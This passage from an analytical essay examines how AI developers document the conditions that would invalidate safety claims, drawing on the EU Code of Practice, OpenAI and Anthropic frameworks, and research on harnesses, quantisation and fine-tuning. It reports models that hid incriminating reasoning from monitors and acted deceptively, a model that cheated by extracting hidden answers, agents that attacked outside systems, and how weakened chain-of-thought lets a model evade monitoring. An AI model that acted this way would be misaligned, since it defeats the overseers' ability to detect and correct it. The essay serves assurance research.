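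If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. It must then give the AI Office the update within five business days of its own managers approving it. A developer that noticed a weakness on 1 March and spent six weeks on the update could comply even if the AI Office didn't receive the new report until mid-April. Serious incidents have fixed deadlines, such as five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing has changed.

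Two further rules in the appendices depend on the developer knowing what its conclusion relies on. The first is that the more a decision depends on a safeguard, such as a filter, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. The second, on marginal claims, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, which exempts the developer from some duties, including outside evaluation. If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because someone finds a serious fault in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the skipped work. That is a long time to keep a model on the market after the main reason for considering it safe has disappeared.

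### Whom the Code binds and who reads the reports

The Code is voluntary, so a company may meet its obligations under the AI Act another way. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. They warned that the law's threshold, a training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations, might cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the European Commission adjusted it.

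The chapter applies to companies that provide models, not systems. If the developer of the chemistry assistant builds on another company's model, only the other company has to write a Model Report. That company should update the report when customers start integrating the model in materially different ways, but it can do so only if it finds out about the change.

The AI Office receives the full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to include the invalidating conditions.

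It is unfortunate when the conditions that would invalidate a safety claim are not published, because customers are often the first to know that one has occurred. A company that connects a model to a new tool knows about the tool months before the model's provider does. Some conditions would help attackers if published, such as the exact failure rate at which a filter counts as broken, but others would not, such as "customers connect the model to laboratory equipment".

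In their July 2025 statement, the chairs expressed concern about enforcement. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, which would be especially useful for reporting invalidating conditions, since an employee may know that one has occurred while the Office still has only the old report. With few staff to check, the Office would have to rely mainly on developers to report that their own justifications had failed.

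### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes publicly how the company meets the requirements of the European Code and of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026 and explained that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In the new framework, OpenAI says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This wording closely follows Measure 7.2. The section containing it gives no example of a condition, so readers can't judge from that section whether the conditions OpenAI has committed to writing are any good.

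The same document does contain statements that work like conditions. OpenAI divides each kind of risk into tiers of capability. For cyber offence, a model reaches the third tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A claim that a model is safe to release because it is below that tier would fail if the model reached it. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

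Such a finding led OpenAI to expand its monitoring in August 2026. The company already required monitoring for training and tests in which models at the level of its Sol model or above used tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra after determining on 7 August that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment and had validated its safeguards.

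OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, reports that if someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security vulnerability, OpenAI wants the team to immediately start a plan for pausing all related runs.

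This is a published invalidating condition, though a very broad one. Under OpenAI's guideline, the first step is to stop the work, whereas a Model Report under the Code only has to state the conditions and then be updated. OpenAI's guidelines are narrower in scope, however. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment inside and outside the company, so they cover only part of the whole-life safety case that Feakins and colleagues want.

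OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, describes the later stages. The company's protections differ by stage. In research, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. Once people start using the model for practical work, alignment and system-level controls become more important. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, adds that employees can give internally deployed models access to Slack, code repositories and much of the internet, and that OpenAI is particularly concerned about data leaks in that setting.

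A single list of conditions would therefore be a poor fit. The conditions in the table are illustrations and do not come from OpenAI.

| Stage | What OpenAI relies on more heavily | A suitable invalidating condition |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxing and monitoring | A model in training reaches the live internet by any route |
| Internal deployment | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring | A model sends company data to a destination nobody has approved |
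| External deployment | Alignment and system-level controls | The released version does worse on alignment tests than the version OpenAI assessed |

OpenAI has withheld a model after results similar to those in the last row. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said it did not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and more often went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A comparison with the previous model is an easy condition to write down, but it only works if the previous model was acceptable. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's safety-case guidelines would be far better than current practice if the company fully implemented them, though he was unsure that they would be enough.

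Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues from eight numbered claims, and the negation of any claim the argument needs is a possible invalidating condition. Anthropic also judges that Mythos 5.1's weaknesses keep it below the CB-2 threshold, so a more specific condition would be that a new version no longer shows these weaknesses in expert trials. This condition would require the kind of check Anthropic made when it re-examined the weaknesses for Opus 5.5.

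### Readable reasoning as a worked condition

Developers run monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of mistakes or unsafe behaviour. In its November post, OpenAI writes that "effective monitoring depends on model monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can detect these problems from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. To turn this dependency into an invalidating condition, OpenAI would need to specify a measure of monitorability and the level at which it would stop relying on its monitors.

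An invented example shows how to find that level. A company lets an AI agent work on its internal software and claims that a monitor catches at least 85% of the agent's attempts to get round a restriction. In tests, the agent mentions what it is doing in 90% of these attempts. The monitor catches 95% of the attempts that the agent mentions and 40% of the others, where it has to rely on the agent's actions alone. Overall, it catches 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 40% = 89.5% of attempts, so the claim is correct.

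The next model mentions only 70% of its attempts. The monitor now catches 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 40% = 78.5%, and the share it misses has roughly doubled, from 10.5% to 21.5%. The monitor itself hasn't changed, so a record that listed only safeguards would give no warning. The claim becomes false when the agent mentions fewer than about 82% of its attempts. With a small margin, the invalidating condition could be "in the standard test, the agent mentions fewer than 85% of its attempts".

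This worry is realistic, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring may still have been adequate, since a monitor can also examine actions, but any claim about monitoring that OpenAI had based on tests of the predecessor would have needed rechecking. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, and therefore proposes that the criteria for letting models pass a first capability threshold should focus on monitorability. If OpenAI is right, less readable reasoning is easy to foresee, and a developer that relies on monitoring has little excuse for not listing it among the conditions that would invalidate its claim.

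The Code mentions the same example but gives it less force. Under Measure 7.5, the European Commission wants developers to tell the AI Office about material changes relevant to the risks, for instance "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". Measure 7.6, which lists grounds for updating the report, doesn't mention legibility. So a developer must revise its report after a decline in legibility only if it has listed such a decline as a condition, or if the decline materially undermines the justification in some other way. Independent evaluators have some chance of noticing a decline, because developers must generally give them access to the reasoning of their most capable models on the market.

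Less readable reasoning can also weaken the evidence for other claims. The Code's glossary mentions legible and representative reasoning as one way to show that a test is sound. Testers may have relied on a model's reasoning to conclude that it wasn't deliberately underperforming. If the reasoning becomes less informative, that conclusion becomes weaker, and the developer could lose confidence in the older test result as well as in a monitor.

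A condition can refer to a cause as well as a symptom. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, the programs that score the model during training, so that it doesn't learn to evade monitors that read that reasoning. A developer that follows this advice could add the condition "a grader had access to the model's reasoning during training". It could check its training records for this before running any test, and if a grader did have access, it would have reason to be more suspicious of a good monitorability score.

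The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's framework come too late to serve this purpose. At the second tier, a model can evade chain-of-thought monitoring. At the third, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. By then, a claim that depends on monitoring has lost most of its support. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, so it may still add earlier warning signs.

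### Conditions that never trigger

A developer can technically satisfy Measure 7.2 with conditions that are almost certain never to occur. "Someone proves that the assistant has caused a mass poisoning" would invalidate the 0.5% claim, but the claim could be false for years before that happened. A sensible condition, such as the 7% limit for other languages, can be equally useless if nobody takes the measurement.

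Sometimes the measurement doesn't detect the change. OpenAI wants to base its proposed capability thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, in combination with other tests. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values from different companies are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

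Conditions more often fail because their wording is vague. Most of the Code's grounds for an update contain the word "materially", and the developer first judges what is material. A company that would have to delay a product if a change were material has a reason to find it immaterial. Such delays can be expensive. Help Net Security reports that stricter security brought OpenAI significant costs and delayed its research, and that the monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computation it covers.

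One defence is to decide in advance what to do if a doubt can't be resolved. When OpenAI's monitoring system escalates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the teams responsible have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under Measure 7.6, by contrast, a developer has to update its Model Report only once it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been weakened. Thirty minutes is too short to revise a Model Report, but a developer could apply OpenAI's principle with a longer deadline, for instance by withdrawing a claim if it can't confirm within two weeks that a suspected condition has not occurred.

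Another defence is to have someone else look for weaknesses. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, as 卜 describes them, a member of a different team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. All of these people still work for OpenAI, but a dissenter could criticise a list of conditions in an afternoon by imagining several cases in which the claim was plainly false and checking whether any condition would have been triggered. For the chemistry assistant, a filter that missed 60% of what refusal training missed would trigger the first condition in the table, but a sudden rise in students disguising their requests as translation exercises would go undetected unless the testers had included such disguises.

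### Circumstances that nobody foresaw

The translation exercises also illustrate that a list contains only what its authors thought of, which is the other weakness of this approach. Careful wording reduces the problem. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet through a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. An author couldn't reasonably be expected to have listed that flaw beforehand, but the condition "a model in training reaches the live internet by any route" would have covered it because it names the protection that fails without specifying the cause.

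For everything else, the Code relies on a general duty. The five grounds in Measure 7.6 are only examples, and the developer must update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. This also gives developers less reason to write a narrow list, since an event can require an update even if the developer didn't list it. The European Commission's chapter supports this duty with several ways of finding unexpected problems. Developers have to monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, or studies of how people use the model. They have to take account of incidents involving similar models, so a problem that one company didn't expect can become one that others can foresee. They also have to check again at each six-monthly update, even if nothing seems to have gone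 wrong.

The general duty is necessary, but it is harder to apply than the listed conditions. A programmer can check a planned mobile app against a written condition without knowing the justification. To recognise that something unlisted has undermined the justification, they would need to know it and understand how it works. The developer therefore still needs to write down the justification as well as the conditions, and Measure 7.2 sensibly asks for both.

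The developer may also need facts that the argument did not use. The Code notes that information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident, so it asks developers to record relevant information beforehand. Developers must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into other systems, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and show them to the AI Office on request.

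## Whether any part of an AI system can safely be left off the list

Keeping detailed records for ten years makes most sense if facts that look unimportant now may turn out to matter. A sceptic would go further and argue that any change to an AI system might alter its behaviour, because that behaviour is learned from data, and that nobody can tell which changes will do so without trying them. If the sceptic is right, anyone who uses the working test to classify a fact as a description is guessing.

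### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, sums up this worry as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Engineers divide conventional software into modules so that they can change one without disturbing the others. A learned model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter how much weight the model gives to the others. The same principle applies to learning settings, the choice of training data and "essentially every other possible tweak".

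"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes a company that introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones among the model's inputs to ease the transition. The old numbers seem redundant, but the model still relies on them for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies them, and the predictions go wrong. Before the failure, most people documenting the system would have treated the old numbers as descriptive detail rather than as something a safety claim depends on.

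The paper draws on experience with prediction systems and contains no measurements. Even if its slogan is true and every change alters a system's behaviour, the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow, because a safety claim fails only if the behaviour gets worse by more than the claim allows. If the chemistry assistant's safeguards fail independently, it gives harmful answers to 0.02% of harmful requests, and that rate could rise 25-fold before it reached the 0.5% limit. So the dispute is largely about how big the effects are, which researchers have since measured by changing one component and keeping the others fixed.

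### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions that the ARC Prize foundation uses to test how well AI agents learn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. The two best runs used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, but the gap is just as clear at equal effort.

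| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort also affects the score differently in each column, which helps the sceptic even more. With the Provider Adapter, it hardly changes the score, so someone who had tested only that harness would have called reasoning effort a description. With the Standard harness, the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort. Whether one setting matters can therefore depend on another, and testing each setting in a single configuration won't reveal this.

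OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained the model's reasoning and summarised older messages instead of dropping them. Leaving out the harness can badly mislead readers. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

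These scores measure ability, so they are most relevant to claims that a model can't do something dangerous. A model that fails a test in a harness with poor memory may succeed in a product with a better harness. The harness can also affect how often a model misbehaves. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Using the production harness and system prompt could reduce the measured tendency to attack systems outside the task more than 100-fold. The paper cautions that this figure applies only to that evaluation. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the figure doesn't show how much either contributed.

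Sometimes the harness makes little difference. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares four models on 58 chains of coding tasks, and 67–90% of chains got the same verdict under a different harness. But one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke tests it was supposed to keep working in 36–62% of chains under the other harnesses, compared with 26% under the original. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree on which models are best, and its reliability score ranges from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another.

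Chance also explains some of the differences in scores. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on 15 retail tasks by up to 0.267, but rerunning another model without changing anything moved its score by 0.133. A developer who tests a change should therefore rerun the unchanged system too.

### The scoring rule

A result can depend on a choice made after the model has finished. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

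- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure;
- about 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and the 95% interval around the second one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. A developer who used 11.3 hours as evidence that the model was not dangerously capable would have to list the scoring rule as a dependency. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based that judgement on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, so its conclusion didn't depend on the choice of scoring rule.

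### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little. GPT-4o again became misaligned, with increases of 13.4 percentage points on their general test and 23.1 points on deception.

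The effect was much less common in the 12 open models tested. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in just one run, although both runs used the same data. The runs differed in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, and hardly anyone would list that as a dependency. These mixed results may partly reflect noise, but they make it risky to assume that a second run will produce an equally safe model.

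The measured size of the effect also depends on the questions asked. The original eight questions, chosen because the answers were interesting, gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data could determine whether the effect appeared.

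It may be possible to predict or avoid misalignment from fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted alignment scores after fine-tuning from a model's internal activity beforehand. Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that in one of their models, early stopping only suppressed the misaligned behaviour. A developer who fine-tunes the chemistry assistant to explain reactions more clearly should still rerun the tests with harmful requests.

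### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. Many people would call the result the same model, so quantisation is easy to leave off the list. They often check only whether the smaller copy still writes well.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and quantisation format. In ten of them, quality did not fall, or barely fell, but the share of harmful requests the model refused dropped by 11 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a small Llama model scored about eight points higher on a standard quality measure after quantisation. The less aggressive formats were much safer. Three of them, which use five to eight bits per weight, changed the refusal rate, as judged by another model, by less than three points.

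*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. When Kaya started each reply with a few words of compliance, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. On ordinary jailbreak prompts, the copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original (34.8%, down from 45.0%), but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The third model showed no significant shift.

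Kaya then altered the original weights by the same amount as quantisation does, but in random patterns, and behaviour shifted by close to zero on average. Reversing the real rounding error appeared to push behaviour in the opposite direction, and halving it reduced the shift. The pattern of the errors therefore mattered more than their overall size, so a developer can't leave a change off the list just because it is small. Halving Llama's rounding error left the usual measure of text prediction almost unchanged but lowered the model's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 percentage points.

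The results for the 8-bit copies give some support to the view that a part can safely be left off the list. The copies produced different text for most prompts, and the verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 3–10% of prompts. But the overall rate of harmful replies, which is what the 0.5% claim concerns, did not change significantly.

### The system prompt

A system prompt, which made a tenfold difference for Claude Fable 5.1, can lower the rate of harmful answers in two ways. It can help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it can make the model readier to refuse everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. If a model refuses a share H of unsafe requests and a share F of safe ones, then:

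- discriminability is d′ = z(H) − z(F);
- the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. With variation due to other factors set aside, the type of prompt accounted for 28.6% of the remaining variation in the criterion (how readily a model refuses) but only 8.0% in discriminability (how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones). Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The results for the three most advanced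 models are less certain because they were tested on only about 30 requests each.

In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a prompt designed to improve refusals raised the share of unsafe requests that a model refused from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised the share of safe requests refused from 13.2% to 24.0%. The criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, fell from 0.44 to −0.04. Discriminability, which measures how well the model separates unsafe requests from safe ones, rose only from 1.34 to 1.50. With 450 requests, a gain that small could be due to chance. Most of the apparent improvement in safety came from the model refusing more requests of both kinds.

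The prompt is therefore a dependency of the 0.5% claim and of any claim that the assistant answers legitimate chemistry questions. Other claims may not depend on it. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), lengthening the system prompt barely changed models' accuracy on questions within their subject, but in one test of off-topic requests, it raised a Qwen model's refusals from 2.5% to 23.5%.

### Grok's failure in July 2025

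All of these are experiments, but a similar change has caused trouble in a public chatbot. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot. It said the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI then removed the deprecated code and restructured the system.

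This is xAI's account, and the company presumably preferred to clear its model of blame. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a change made a few days earlier to Grok's published system prompt, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed too. Either way, a safety claim that depended only on the model's weights would have given no warning.

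Most authors would leave deprecated code, which developers have marked for removal, off a list of dependencies. Sculley and colleagues warn about abandoned code that remains in a running system, citing Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

### Changes that made little difference

To leave a component off the list, a developer needs evidence that changing it does not affect the safety claim. An equivalence test can provide this evidence if the developer chooses a margin beforehand and the data rule out any larger difference. A test that only fails to find a difference is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a large difference.

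*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct questions with three kinds of harness on six leading models, using 60,112 scored answers to questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusal. One harness has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another uses several agents. Each of these lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the paper's margin of two points. The third harness splits a question among several workers and combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, mainly because most workers never received the multiple-choice options.

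This is the best evidence that a developer can sometimes change a harness safely, but the effects varied widely between models. On questions about flattery, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so an average over six models is a poor guide to the effect on the one a developer uses. Gringras also found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed the scores by about 5 to 20 points, so the question format often affected measured safety more than the harness did.

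A result of this kind also covers only the behaviour tested. When the reply began with words of compliance, the 4-bit copy of Llama was equivalent to the original, within five points, according to Kaya's automatic judge. On ordinary jailbreak prompts, the same copy differed from the original by 10.3 points.

The margin must also suit the claim. A change could raise the chemistry assistant's rate of harmful answers from 0.02% to 2%, four times the claim's 0.5% limit, and still be within Gringras's two-point margin. The margin for this claim would have to be less than half a percentage point, which requires a much larger test.

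### Depending on a measured property

The sceptic's argument is strongest against a list that ties a claim to the exact identity of every part. A claim can instead depend on a measured property with a tolerance. The developer of the chemistry assistant could write, "In a test with 4,000 harmful requests, the complete assistant gives at most 12 harmful answers." If the true rate were exactly 0.5%, the test would produce 20 harmful answers on average, and would produce 12 or fewer only about one time in 25. The developer may change the harness, the prompt or the number of bits per weight, as long as the new version passes the test before release.

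On this approach, "changing anything changes everything" is a reason to retest after every change rather than to stop making changes. Sculley and colleagues themselves recommend monitoring a system's predictions for changes as they occur. Kaya's method of giving the old and new versions the same requests shows both whether the change made a difference and whether the new version passes.

The test must measure the property that the claim is about. Kadadekar's figures show that a quality score can be a poor substitute for a safety test. Even a safety test can be too narrow. According to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, Anthropic argues in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests miss models that refuse at first but give in after several follow-up questions. Anthropic also warns that an automated judge may rate a harmful answer as safe because it contains a warning. The judge and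 the form of the test therefore belong on the list too.

Somebody also has to know that the system has changed. A monthly test would probably not have helped xAI during those 16 hours. The developer therefore still needs to record the exact versions of the weights, prompt and harness, for example with the cryptographic hashes that Zhao recommends, so that any difference triggers a retest. A new version no longer invalidates the claim if the assistant passes the retest.

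Running 4,000 requests after every small edit would be expensive, especially if two chemists judge each answer. A cheaper check can help decide which versions to test fully first. Kadadekar built one based on changes in how a model words its refusals. The check flagged all ten dangerous combinations and put 23 of 45 quantised versions in a low-risk group. But he chose its cut-off using the same data, so it would need recalibrating before being used elsewhere.

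### Designing the system so that less matters

Retesting alone may not be enough if the permitted failure rate is extremely low. To support a limit of one harmful answer per million requests, for instance, a developer would need to run about three million test requests that resemble real use, with no failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, therefore recommend designing the system so that the safety claim depends on as little of the AI as possible. In this approach, the developer surrounds the AI with simpler "guards", some of them conventional programs that engineers can understand thoroughly. The claim then needs only weak assumptions about how the AI behaves. They contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training and testing.

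The chemistry assistant could have a guard, an ordinary program that releases an answer only if every sentence appears word for word in an approved textbook. The developer could then replace the model, fine-tune it or change its prompt, and students would still see only approved sentences. The safety claim would depend on the guard, on the textbooks, and on there being no other route from the model to the student. The developer would also need evidence that nobody can assemble approved sentences into dangerous instructions. With this guard, the assistant could do little more than a search engine.

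An output filter leaves far more freedom, but it has to recognise harmful text in any wording, so in practice it is a learned model too. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard may itself need AI. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, has to know where the other vehicles are, which usually requires AI. They suggest backing up such a guard with a chain of simpler or different guards, ending in conventional ones, and restricting the conditions in which each has to work.

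An AI filter can still shorten the list, though less reliably. If failures are independent, the filter and the account check together let through 1% of harmful requests without refusal training. Halving the filter's miss rate to 2.5% would lower this to 0.5%, and the developer could drop refusal training from the argument. But the filter's miss rate would still depend on which model wrote the answers, even though the developer had left the model out of the argument.

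Different guards can also fail together, like the filter and refusal training. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one model in a group can make the group less accurate if that model's remaining errors coincide more often with the other models' errors. Bloomfield and Rushby write that many serious accidents happen when components that all work correctly interact in a way nobody anticipated.

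### What a developer can leave off

The evidence supports leaving some facts off the list, but often only under a condition. The table applies it to the 0.5% claim.

| Fact | Can the developer leave it off? |
|---|---|
| Licence, contact address, source of funding | Yes, because changing them doesn't change what the assistant does |
| Cloud region | Yes, if the new servers use the same chips and software; otherwise, retest |
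| A model behind a conventional guard | Yes, if the argument doesn't rely on the model's behaviour and nothing bypasses the guard |
| A component that passed an equivalence test | Yes, for the changes tested, in the configuration tested, if the margin is small enough for the claim |
| Number of bits per weight | No; 8-bit copies have done well, but each copy needs its own test |
| Harness, system prompt, fine-tuning | No; retest after a change |
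| Scoring rule and judge | No; changing them alters what the test result means |
| Old code that can still affect requests or answers | No; remove it or list it |

The entry for the cloud region is a small concession to the sceptic, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently, which could change individual answers. Kaya's 8-bit results suggest that the overall rate would probably hold, but they cover only three small models, which is weak evidence for a claim with a limit of 0.5%.

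By default, a component belongs on the list if it can affect the answers and nobody has tested a change to it. This need not make the list endless. A harness may have hundreds of settings, but the developer can cover them all with a single entry, "harness version 5; retest after any change", which includes the settings nobody has realised are important.

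## Whether recorded dependencies are acted on when the system changes

An entry such as "harness version 5; retest after any change" prevents harm only if the engineer who changes the harness reads it and runs the test. When a change breaks something that a safety claim depends on, the record can have failed in three ways:

- **Unrecorded:** nobody wrote the dependency down.
- **Recorded but unseen:** somebody wrote it down, but the people who made or approved the change didn't know about it, or didn't know that it had stopped being true.
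- **Seen but not acted on:** people knew about the dependency, or had signs that it had failed, and carried on.

Better documentation can prevent the first failure and perhaps the second, but it helps less with the third, where people already have the information. Accident inquiries are a good source on all three because investigators can question staff and read internal papers. However, they examine only failures, so they miss cases where an engineer reads a record and cancels a dangerous change.

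### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course less than a minute into its flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to Ariane 4 software that engineers had reused in the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement.

One part of this software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 5 it had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because earlier Ariane rockets had needed it in case of a late hold in the countdown. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity to a 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The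 flight therefore depended on horizontal velocity staying low during those 40 seconds, as it had on Ariane 4.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error, but protected only four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision. But the Board found no reference to the justification in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documentation had obscured the assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately.

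The assumption was therefore recorded but unseen, although it's unclear how precisely anyone had stated it, since the Board also found that nobody had fully understood what values the variable could take after lift-off. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path, which contradicted the assumption, out of the unit's specification, so a reviewer who found the assumption could not have checked it against that document. A record of dependencies has the same weakness if it states a limit but nobody states the new value to compare with it.

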